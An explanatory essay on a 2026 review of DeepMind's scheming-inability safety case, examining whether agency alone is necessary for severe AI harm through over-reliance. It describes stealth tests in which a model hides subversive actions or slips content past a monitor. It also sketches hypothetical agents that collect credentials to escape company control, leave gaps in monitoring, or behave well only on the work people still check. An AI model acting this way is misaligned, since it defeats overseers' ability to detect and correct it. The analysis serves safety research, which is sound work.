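# Agency as the necessary capability for catastrophic AI harm

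## What do agency, situational awareness, scheming and alignment mean?

In April 2026, a team of outside reviewers argued that agency is the only capability an AI system strictly needs for one of the four routes to severe harm they had examined. They added that all future models will have agency by design, and that this route can lead to harm even with a fully aligned model if people oversee it inadequately.

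Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues made the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They were reviewing a document in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. The route to harm in question is slow. An organisation hands more and more of its work to AI, its staff check less and less of it, and eventually nobody there understands the systems well enough to notice a failure and fix it. Nearly every important word in the claim is a technical term, and researchers use several of these terms in more than one way, so whether the claim is true depends a good deal on which meanings one picks.

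### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capability to plan and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none, while a program that can search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay when asked to book the cheapest flight to Oslo has a fair amount. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, including goal-directedness, planning and learning. It attributes a little agency even to a robot vacuum cleaner, because the machine learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up. Anyone who claims that agency is necessary for some harm therefore needs to say how much is necessary.

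Autonomy, as distinct from agency, is how far people allow a system to act without their approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with two agents. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent that can browse the web and run code, but stops to ask its user before going on, has more agency and less autonomy. In their view, developers choose the level of autonomy, and it does not simply rise as models improve.

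An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval first. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), bases a governance scheme for AI agents on this comparison with employees. The scheme rates what an agent can do on one five-point scale and what it may do on another. The organisation chooses a permitted level no higher than the capability level, according to the risk and how easily people could undo the agent's actions.

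Some writers don't distinguish between these terms. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests of "autonomy" are tests of capability, because they measure whether an agent finishes the task but not how much it involves its user along the way. Barrett and colleagues explain agency in terms of a "capacity for autonomous action", which refers to what a system can do, whatever its owners permit.

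Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer the most usable breakdown of agency. They score a system from 0 to 5 on four axes, and autonomy is one of them, in the sense of a capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. It depends both on how much the system can change and on how much its surroundings matter, so that complete control of a simulated world earns the same score (3) as a limited ability to act in the physical one. Goal complexity runs from a single aim that the system pursues directly, through aims that it must break into many subgoals and balance against each other, to a system that generates goals of its own. Generality is breadth, from one game to every kind of human mental work. Their worked examples include two language models that are now old, but the contrasts still hold:

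| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo mastered its game but gets the lowest efficacy score in the table because its actions affect only the game. The car has a narrow range of skills but could easily kill someone. Claude's higher efficacy comes from its tools, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on what people connect it to. Agency in this sense belongs to the model together with the software around it, so testing the model alone can miss some of it.

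A coding assistant shows how these things shift in practice. At the lowest of Feng and colleagues' five levels, where the user is an "operator", the assistant suggests the rest of a line, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. At the second level, the programmer describes a bug, and the assistant reads the files, drafts a plan, edits the code and runs the tests, while the programmer works alongside it and can take over at any time. At the third, the programmer only comments on the plan and the results. At the fourth, the programmer sees little more than a request to approve the finished change. At the fifth, the assistant writes the change, merges it and deploys it to the live servers by itself, while people have a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

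Completing a line takes very little agency. From the bug fix onwards, the model could be the same at every level, with only its permissions changing. The stakes also change. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits (saved changes in a shared code store) as reversible, unlike commands to a chemical plant, because the team can return to an earlier version. Putting code on live servers is only partly reversible, because restoring the earlier code doesn't undo harm already done, such as an hour of failed customer payments. The upper levels can also be similar in risk. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only one quick click of approval to take a risky action is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval.

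### Awareness, scheming, stealth and alignment

Situational awareness is a system's ability to acquire and use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a model's knowledge of itself (which model it is and how it works), inference about its present situation, and action that fits those inferences. Like the other terms here, situational awareness describes what a system does and doesn't imply consciousness.

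The division helps explain evidence that otherwise looks contradictory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Yet Uuk and colleagues, who assessed studies of models released up to mid-2025, judged that the evidence leaned weakly against situational awareness. Much of their difficulty was with self-knowledge, which existing tests cannot easily distinguish from memorised text. Recognising a test depends on inference instead, so a model could do it well and still have a poor grasp of its own workings.

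Scheming means pursuing goals that developers did not intend while hiding this from them. Some sources use the word for an ability instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio's assessment, lists scheming as a capability, meaning the ability to reach goals in ways that involve evading oversight. A system could have that ability and never use it. Scheming requires some agency because it involves planning towards a goal, but an agent can plan and act without scheming.

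Stealth, which is narrower still, is the ability to act without overseers noticing, whatever the purpose. For example, a company might ask an agent to probe its network without setting off the alarms and then report to the head of security. The agent needs stealth for this job, but it is doing what everyone responsible for it wants.

Alignment concerns a system's aims. Uuk and colleagues call a system "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and a fully aligned model meets that standard. Other writers measure alignment against the wishes of users or of society. These standards can conflict, as when a model refuses a user's request because its developers trained it to. Under any of these definitions, an aligned model can still make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's researchers list mistakes as a source of risk separate from misalignment.

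An AI system could have some of these properties without the others. For example, suppose a coding agent is told to delete old test records. It has passwords for two databases but no information about which one is live. It makes a plan, writes a script, runs it and deletes a week of customers' orders. The agent has plenty of agency and no hidden aim, but it did not know it was working on the system that real customers use. More situational awareness would have prevented the harm, which is one reason to be careful about treating awareness only as a danger sign. Barrett and colleagues also point out that developers want it in their products because it makes agents more useful.

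A model can be situationally aware without deceiving anyone. For example, it might write in its reasoning that a task looks artificial and is probably a test, tell the tester so, and then do the task as well as it can. A fully aligned model can also make mistakes. An agent assigned to speed up a payment system might have exactly the goal its developers want and all the information it needs about its surroundings, but overlook a rounding rule that applies to one currency. If the tests don't cover it either, the faulty change goes out to every customer. A careful reviewer might have caught the mistake, but better aims would not have prevented it.

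### Loss of control and severe harm

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive form, people give up control by delegating important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or by trusting the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can lead people to delegate more than they otherwise would, because a company that delegates less may fall behind.

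The route that Barrett and colleagues describe is passive loss of control, which has been studied less than the active form. The 2025 edition defines the passive form, then turns to the active one, noting that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study". The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control sets passive scenarios aside in a footnote, and Uuk and colleagues exclude them from their assessment. Most of the evidence on loss of control therefore bears only indirectly on the claim about agency.

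Definitions of loss of control also differ in how severe the loss must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares the 2025 Report, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires only that humans be losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Barrett and colleagues describe a "functional" loss of control, which is much closer to the European definition. In their account, control depends on people understanding what a system is doing and being able to intervene, so it shrinks as their understanding does, even if the model never resists. A company that had lost control in this sense could perhaps still switch everything off and rebuild at great expense, and the Report's definition would then not apply.

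Uuk and colleagues hold that developer-alignment is sufficient for control, since a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, while Barrett and colleagues hold that people can lose control of a fully aligned system. Both can be right, because they mean different things by control. An aligned system will accept correction from its developers, but somebody has to notice that it needs correcting.

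Barrett and colleagues count harm as severe if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They set this threshold themselves because DeepMind's researchers had written elsewhere of incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but left the exact threshold to society. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. By their account, the Act starts at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The British scale puts severe harm at 101 to 1,000 deaths or billions of pounds.

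They cite two software failures, neither caused by AI, that show roughly where the definition's threshold falls. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 meets it, having crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, which is too little to meet the financial threshold. Harm on this scale is far less severe than human extinction, which the literature on loss of control often discusses. The definition also requires a "single incident", so an organisation may loosen its safeguards over years, but the harm itself has to occur in one event.

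### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and safety cases

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire because nothing in the house will burn without it, but it is not sufficient, because houses are full of oxygen and rarely catch fire. An unattended candle under a curtain may be sufficient in an ordinary room, but it is not necessary, because a faulty wire could also start a fire.

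Barrett and colleagues call agency "strictly necessary" for the route to harm they describe, meaning that this route cannot occur without it. Agency alone does not bring about the harm, because the route also depends on people overseeing the system badly, which is not a capability of the AI. They also call situational awareness and scheming "sufficient but not necessary". This is harder to take literally, because a system that knew exactly where it was but could not act would harm nobody. More plausibly, they mean that awareness or scheming could also lead to the harm in a system that already has agency, but that the harm does not depend on either.

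The difference between necessary and sufficient matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for other hazardous technologies, and AI developers have begun to do the same. One way to build a safety case is to name something that the harm requires and show that the system lacks it. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of either. This reasoning holds only if those capabilities are necessary. If some route to severe harm requires neither, a model can fail every test of stealth and situational awareness and still be dangerous.

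## What is the claim that only agency is strictly necessary, and where does it come from?

The claim takes up two sentences in an appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Barrett and his fellow reviewers were looking for ways a model could do severe harm without the two capabilities DeepMind treated as essential, so the claim makes most sense as a reply to DeepMind's argument.

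### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in a paper that is mostly about testing models for stealth and situational awareness. The safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is an inability argument. Nobody can yet verify a model's aims with much confidence, so the researchers assume the worst and try to show that the model lacks the skill to act on harmful aims.

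Phuong and colleagues considered three kinds of harm: sabotage of code, of research, and of decisions, where a model steers people into bad choices. They reasoned that to do any of this, a misaligned model would need at least "basic" situational awareness and would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Ordinary oversight, they argued, has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

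If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness, showing that it lacks either one is enough. DeepMind's researchers tried to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both, using five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model must do something subversive and then remove the traces before a later check. In another, it must get prohibited content past an automated monitor. In most of the awareness tests, the model can finish its task only if it notices a restriction in a configuration file and changes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the most demanding stealth tests and did not reliably get past the hidden restrictions. The researchers expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months.

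Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, repeats the argument that a model would need both capabilities to cause severe harm through the three kinds of sabotage. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and DeepMind judged the model still below the level of concern.

### How the reviewers worked

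Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and AI governance carried out the review, which took about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. A reviewer using it separates a safety case into its claims, the arguments that connect them and the supporting evidence. The reviewer then looks for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might fail, and checks whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

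By that standard, the six found moderate support for the narrow conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the conclusion that matters, which is that the model lacks these capabilities in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of the same configuration-file problem. The tests also didn't clearly separate awareness from agency. A model might understand its situation and still fail because it gave up early or handled its tools clumsily. A low score could therefore reflect weak agency, which tends to improve with each generation of models, and the safety case would then expire sooner than expected.

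The review also has limits. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, as some safety engineers recommend, because people who write a safety case tend to look for support for it. They held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. Phuong clarified the headline claim for them before they started, but they had no back-and-forth with DeepMind after that. Their four pathways for what could go wrong inside Google are possibilities they worked out from public information, not reports of actual events.

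### The support for the situational-awareness requirement

DeepMind's researchers presented the requirement for situational awareness as expert consensus and cited two works. One was a 2022 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which describes how a model could learn to deceive its developers by reasoning about how they train and use it. Barrett and colleagues accept that the report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness. But Cotra doesn't work out how much awareness is needed or how to measure it, so her report can't show that "basic" awareness is the right threshold.

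The other work, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, is a bigger problem for DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers cited it only for its explanation of how situational awareness could help a model deceive people, but it also discusses failures that don't require awareness. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations.

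They also cited three papers on how much awareness a model would need. Two of these mainly measure awareness, which appears to grow with model size, and don't identify a level at which it becomes dangerous. The third, an earlier DeepMind paper, comes closer because it connects a model's knowledge of itself with its ability to use that knowledge. The reviewers concluded that the literature shows only that situational awareness is relevant to safety and a matter of degree.

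How much this weakens the safety case depends on what the case was supposed to prove. If it concerns only scheming, the requirement is hard to dispute, even without citations, because a model can hardly hide its aims from overseers without some idea that it has overseers. The problem is that the headline claim covers every way a misaligned model might cause severe harm. In the text of their paper, Phuong and colleagues usually wrote of severe harm "via scheming", but the headline claim omits those words.

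The reviewers took the broad wording to be intentional. They thought DeepMind was assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that assumption, staff would catch the mistakes that happen in plain view and only hidden sabotage would get through, so stealth would be necessary for severe harm. The requirement for stealth therefore holds only if the oversight works. The reviewers found no threat modelling or worked examples to support this part of the case, and they pointed to CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as companies where ordinary oversight had failed even though nobody was hiding anything.

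### Four pathways to severe harm

To see what the safety case might have missed, the reviewers worked out four pathways of their own and listed the capabilities an AI would need for each.

| Pathway | Capabilities the AI needs | Capabilities that help | Plausibility, in the reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards | Situational awareness ("likely necessary"); coding, in two of the three variants | Stealth | Low to moderate, but rising |
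| People rely too much on AI | Agency | Situational awareness and scheming ("sufficient but not necessary") | High without robust oversight |
| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Coding; some situational awareness and stealth, but less than DeepMind assumed | None listed separately | From low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee makes a mistake | Coding, cybersecurity skill or long-horizon planning, depending on the scenario | Situational awareness, stealth and persuasion | Moderate |

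The reviewers treat over-reliance and the weakening of safeguards as precursors that make a later disaster easier. The other two pathways are ways the disaster itself could happen.

In the pathway where a misaligned model weakens safeguards, a company uses the model to help build the systems that test and monitor AI. The model leaves small gaps in them, and a more capable successor exploits those gaps months or years later. The reviewers largely agree with DeepMind about situational awareness, since a model would probably need it to choose its targets. They disagree about stealth, because an AI that produces more changes than people can read may not have to hide any of them very well.

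Where a misaligned model acts directly, the reviewers' main point is that the software around it, including instructions, stored notes and connected tools, can give it information that it would otherwise have to work out for itself. DeepMind mostly tested the model without these things, so a model that seemed too unaware or too clumsy to cause harm in testing might be more capable in use.

The employee-error pathway involves people who give an AI too much access or too little supervision. The reviewers describe three scenarios:

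- A safety researcher tests an agent in an environment that should be sealed off, but has left it with a powerful account and an open internet connection. The agent collects credentials and sets itself up outside the company's control.
- An engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The changes pass the automatic checks and a colleague approves them. Some time later, an ordinary rise in traffic sets off a chain of failures across Google Cloud, which payment processors, airlines and hospitals depend on.
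- A security engineer in a hurry gives broad access to a tool that finds and fixes software flaws. One of its fixes passes the tests but opens a new hole, and outsiders find it.

The reviewers list situational awareness and stealth as helpful but not necessary in all three scenarios. A model doesn't have to work out its situation if someone has given it the documentation, and it doesn't have to evade a reviewer who isn't looking closely. These accidents could still happen even if DeepMind's tests were right about what Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked.

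The over-reliance pathway is the only one for which the reviewers name agency as the sole requirement, though at least one other also doesn't require DeepMind's two capabilities. The reviewers list the ability to write and modify code for the coding-agent scenario, and cybersecurity skill and long-horizon planning for the badly sealed test. Quoting the claim as a statement about AI catastrophes in general therefore contradicts the rest of their list.

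The table's entries don't use terms quite consistently, though. An agent plans or acts in all three employee-error scenarios, yet their requirements don't include the word "agency". Long-horizon planning is surely part of agency. The mismatch may be because team members worked on separate parts of the review. The table is therefore weak evidence that a coding agent needs no agency, or that an organisation could come to depend on an AI programmer without programming ability.

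### The argument about over-reliance

The pathway begins with an organisation that is pleased with its AI. Set out in steps, the reviewers' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Teams start by using AI for low-risk work, such as documentation, code review and simple tests, and it does the work well.
2. Because it does well, they give it harder tasks and more freedom, and they check it less. A coding agent might start out like a closely supervised junior engineer and end up with the independence of a senior one.
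3. Eventually the AI writes most of the new software, or carries out much of the research on new AI models. The staff understand less and less of what it is doing.
4. As their understanding shrinks, so does their functional control of the AI, even if it is aligned.
5. At some point the organisation can no longer recognise that something has gone wrong, and its safety measures no longer fit the software or research that they were meant to protect.

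The reviewers write that agency is "the only strictly necessary capability". They say future models will all have it "by design", because much of the commercial value of advanced AI comes from its ability to act by itself. They add that the pathway can occur "even with a fully aligned model if oversight is inadequate".

The first three steps are predictions about how organisations behave. The reviewers call the scenarios "highly plausible" in the absence of robust oversight, and add that organisations with decades of experience managing dangerous technology have drifted in this way. They cite no studies in that passage. The fourth step is close to true by definition if control has the reviewers' functional sense, but not if it means only the power to switch a system off.

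The argument is also missing a step. It ends with an organisation that can't see its own failures, which is not yet a severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because that requires a single incident with enormous losses or many casualties. The reviewers say a failure would matter most in the systems for testing AI safety, in security tools, in the training of new models and in the services that customers use, but they don't describe an incident that would cause such harm.

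Their coding-agent scenario could supply one. Suppose a company has spent several years handing its cloud software over to an AI that is aligned and nearly always right. One day the AI misjudges a setting. Five years earlier an engineer would have spotted the problem, but by now the engineers approve its changes as a formality, and none of them knows how the settings interact. The service goes down, and the people who should repair it have to ask the AI how it works. With the two pathways joined this way, the argument does reach severe harm, but it also requires the AI to be able to write code.

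The AI already needed to be competent at its delegated job by the second step, when people extend their trust to it because of its record of good work. A system with initiative but no skill would never earn that record. The claim about agency can survive this objection if agency includes competence at the delegated job. That is a reasonable reading, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, count a system's power to affect its environment and the breadth of its skills as parts of its agency. But this reading makes the claim less striking, because "only agency" then covers most of what makes an AI useful.

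The claim is that catastrophic AI harm requires agency but does not require situational awareness, stealth or scheming. Only the second part matters for the dispute with DeepMind, because a single believable pathway to such harm without stealth or situational awareness is enough to defeat the safety case's main claim. This would be true even if agency were not strictly necessary either.

DeepMind could reply that its researchers were writing about scheming, and that harm through over-reliance isn't scheming. That would be a fair defence of the paper's text, but not of its headline claim, at least as the reviewers understood it. That claim relied on oversight to deal with everything that isn't hidden, and oversight stops doing this as over-reliance develops.

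The safety case covered one model and its immediate successors for about four months, but an organisation might lose control of its AI systems over years and many models. Each model could pass its own assessment while staff understood their systems a little less with every upgrade. An assessment of the latest model's capabilities would not detect this, which is one reason the reviewers want safety cases to cover the organisation as well as the model.

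### "Sufficient but not necessary"

Taken literally, the reviewers' remark that situational awareness and scheming are "sufficient but not necessary" is wrong about awareness being sufficient. A chatbot with no tools can realize that somebody is testing it and still cause no harm.

Scheming comes slightly closer to guaranteeing harm, since a scheming model already has some agency, but it isn't sufficient either. A model might scheme ineptly, lack access to anything important, or be caught by a monitor.

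Other parts of the review support the looser reading, that awareness and scheming can contribute to the harm. In their list of defeaters, the reviewers argue that a model with stealth and no awareness "can still cause severe harm", because someone may give it the information it needs. They argue the same for a model with awareness and no stealth, which might persuade staff to relax their checks, or might act openly if the staff approve of what it is doing. In both cases they claim only that the model *can* cause severe harm, which is much weaker than claiming that it will. For the employee-error scenarios, they use "helpful", which is a better word.

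On this reading, harm from a scheming model also requires less human error. With a fully aligned model, the staff must let their oversight lapse on their own, under the ordinary pressures of cost and convenience. A scheming model could encourage the lapse, for instance by behaving impeccably on the work they still check, and so might defeat oversight good enough to catch honest mistakes. This would explain why the reviewers attach the condition about inadequate oversight to the aligned model in particular.

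### Agency in DeepMind's later framework

DeepMind has since changed how it handles stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, introduced a "tracked capability level" for the two together. A model reaches this level when DeepMind can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. To qualify as stealthy, a model now only has to be able to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which is much easier than matching the most skilled humans. The reviewers had recommended a lower threshold for stealth, but the framework does not link the change to their review. The change does not withdraw DeepMind's earlier claim, because tracked levels are meant to catch risks that appear before a model can do severe harm.

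A model can apparently be quite aware and still fall short of the new level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), released with the model in August, the model correctly recognises when it is in a test but can't get past the test's restrictions. DeepMind has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to its *Model cards* page.

In the framework, Google DeepMind lists agency among several "cross-cutting capabilities" that any risk assessment must examine, alongside tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding, but it sets no threshold for agency. DeepMind sets its critical levels by studying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. If the company added over-reliance to those paths and accepted the reviewers' analysis, the smallest set would be agency alone. That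 threshold would be of little use, because practically every model DeepMind sells as an agent would already exceed it.

The nearest thing in the framework is a critical level for AI research, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. This overlaps with the reviewers' example of an AI that takes over AI research, but a team could lose track of its own work long before the AI could replace everyone on it. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind also lists "systemic dependence on untrusted systems" among the dangers of automated research. It describes an assistant that quietly subverts the work, which is a different problem from an assistant making an honest mistake that nobody is left to notice.

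## Can AI without agency cause severe harm?

AI without agency can cause severe harm in several ways, though most of them lie outside the pathway that the claim about agency describes. If agency is strictly necessary for that pathway, the pathway should never occur without it, so the obvious way to test the claim is to look for a counterexample.

### When a person supplies the plan

Suppose a chat model can answer questions about a dangerous technology in expert detail but can't open a file, send a message or decide what to do next. Someone who wants to hurt a lot of people asks it for help, makes a plan, gathers what they need and carries it out. If thousands of people die, the harm is severe, although the model contributed only expertise and had almost no agency.

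In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list autonomy as one condition for an existential catastrophe that an AI brings about by itself, along with capability, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They write of autonomy where others write of agency, but a model that only answers questions has little of either. They add that such properties are not a universal checklist, because people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. They also note that misuse may begin with a system that is working exactly as intended.

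Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reaches a similar result by classifying six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from humans, AI or both. Chin classifies weapons of mass destruction as "intentional", "competent" and "humans", meaning that a person causes the harm deliberately with help from a capable model. Chin lists developing non-agentic AI as a measure against risks that come from AI systems, and evaluating a model's capabilities as the measure against risks that come from people.

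Some people go further and argue that catastrophe could come as soon as a model is skilled enough, whether or not it can plan. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose work Sienicki and Sienicki discuss, has examined highly capable, agentic systems whose objectives could conflict with human interests. Such a system would be dangerous because it combined great skill with planning and an understanding of what power could do for it. But people could supply the planning and the understanding. An intelligence agency might have a model that is superb at breaking into computers but hopeless at strategy, and its officers could decide when to attack, when to hide and how to respond if the other side notices.

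The officers and the model together form a system that plans and acts, so one could reply that agency is still present. But this makes the claim about agency trivial, because somebody plans every deliberate harm, and agency is necessary for arson in the same sense. The reply also obscures practical differences between people using a model and an AI agent acting on its own. People can direct only so many systems at once, they have to communicate with their accomplices, and the police can arrest them. Restricting who may use a model helps against misuse but does nothing about an agent that its own developers are running.

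A better reply is that Barrett and colleagues made their claim only about over-reliance, where nobody intends harm. Misuse is a different pathway, so cases of it don't count against the claim.

### Advice that nobody checks

Unchecked advice is a harder case for the reviewers, because an organisation does lose its understanding by accident. Suppose a company runs a regional electricity grid. Every morning a model forecasts demand and recommends which power stations to run. The model can't act on its recommendation, so an operator reads it and types it in. In the first year, the operators also check the recommendation against their own calculation. By the tenth year they have stopped checking, and the people who knew how to do the calculation have retired. Then comes a freeze colder than anything in the model's data. The recommendation is badly wrong, no one can tell, and several million people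 lose power.

This is very close to the reviewers' story, yet the model has no more agency than a weather forecast.

Perhaps over-reliance requires only that people delegate, which they can do even to things that have no agency. A bank that automatically refuses every applicant with a credit score below 600 has delegated the decision to the score. Barrett and colleagues say that people keep control of a system by understanding its operational state and being able to intervene when it departs from its task. The grid operators lost that understanding first. After enough years they could not usefully intervene either, because they could no longer calculate a schedule to replace a bad one.

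Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to express this. They write the gap between AI's capabilities and people's control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The formula is only shorthand, since nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap does not in itself show that control is inadequate. They give the condition for a widening gap as

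dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

An AI that never improves can satisfy this condition. Its capabilities stay constant, so the left side is zero, and the gap widens whenever people's control declines. The grid company could have used the same model for all ten years. The formula doesn't require that model to be an agent.

In the reviewers' defence, both of their examples involve AI taking over whole jobs, which it could hardly do without agency, and they weren't describing every way in which an organisation might stop understanding its tools. When AI only gives advice, a person still has to carry out every action. This limits the pace, because one operator can type in only so many schedules a day, and it gives the operator a chance to notice that a number looks odd. An agent that makes thousands of changes overnight removes both protections.

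How well the protections work depends on whether people use them. A programmer who pastes in a chat model's code without reading it has hardly more control than one whose agent commits the code directly.

Whether the pathway needs agency therefore depends on how one describes it. Handing over whole jobs requires agency almost by definition, but unchecked delegation is enough to start people depending on systems that nobody understands any more.

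### Gradual disempowerment

The same issue arises for society as a whole. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they think it could happen: AI replaces people's labour and takes over economic decisions, AI-generated content changes how culture develops, and governments run efficiently on AI without much democratic participation. The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, and that this dependence could disappear. It doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a machine that seizes power.

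Some parts of this process need much more agency than others. An AI that replaces an office of accountants needs enough agency to do their work, but a model that writes songs and articles on request may have a large effect on culture with very little planning. In government, legislators could still vote on every law, without formally delegating anything, while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and explained existing law.

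Disempowerment also differs from severe harm as Barrett and colleagues define it. It accumulates across a society and might never involve a single disastrous incident. Heavy reliance on AI isn't enough to cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For disempowerment to become permanent, people would have to lose these too, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that this step needs a separate argument. Similarly, a company that relies on AI for nearly everything may still be able to recover if it keeps a team that can run its systems by hand.

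Critics doubt that people would let things go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem much better once it has started, and they can use powerful AI to help them, provided that it isn't severely misaligned. The essay also disputes that delegating decisions to AI means losing control. An aligned AI might handle complex problems better than the people it replaced, which would increase everyone's effective control. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake.

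Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. If one company lets its AI decide everything while a rival keeps people in charge, the first will be faster and cheaper, and it may drive the rival out of business even if both AIs do exactly what their owners ask. Critics answer that an aligned AI could compete just as hard while leaving the owners with the final say, so the owners would lose very little by staying in charge. Much of this disagreement is about how much of a disadvantage human control will be, which nobody has yet been able to measure.

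Jedlička objects on more sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People notice what is happening to their society, argue about it, organise and sometimes revolt. How they react depends on what they believe about AI as well as on what it does. Jedlička therefore expects the spread of AI to branch, reverse or change suddenly in ways that a smooth decline doesn't capture. He also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause great upheaval before any such AI exists. The paper's historical cases are mainly illustrations, which make resistance seem likely but can't show that it would succeed.

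These objections work fairly well against the early stages of over-reliance in a single organisation. If a company's AI starts to fail visibly, managers can bring back the old reviews, and engineers, customers, insurers and regulators will press them to do so. The objections are weaker when the AI is nearly always right, because it produces few small failures for people to react to or learn from, and the staff who could have spotted the warning signs are losing the skills to do so. Asking an honest AI for help doesn't solve this, because it can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

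### Software that only follows instructions

Ordinary software can do enormous damage without agency. A program that sends an update to every computer on a list doesn't choose the list, judge the update or respond when the computers start to crash. Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading losses as evidence that harm on this scale does not require stealth, and the two cases are equally good evidence that it does not require agency. In the reviewers' analysis, the harm resulted from access to a privileged route into live systems and the failure of ordinary controls.

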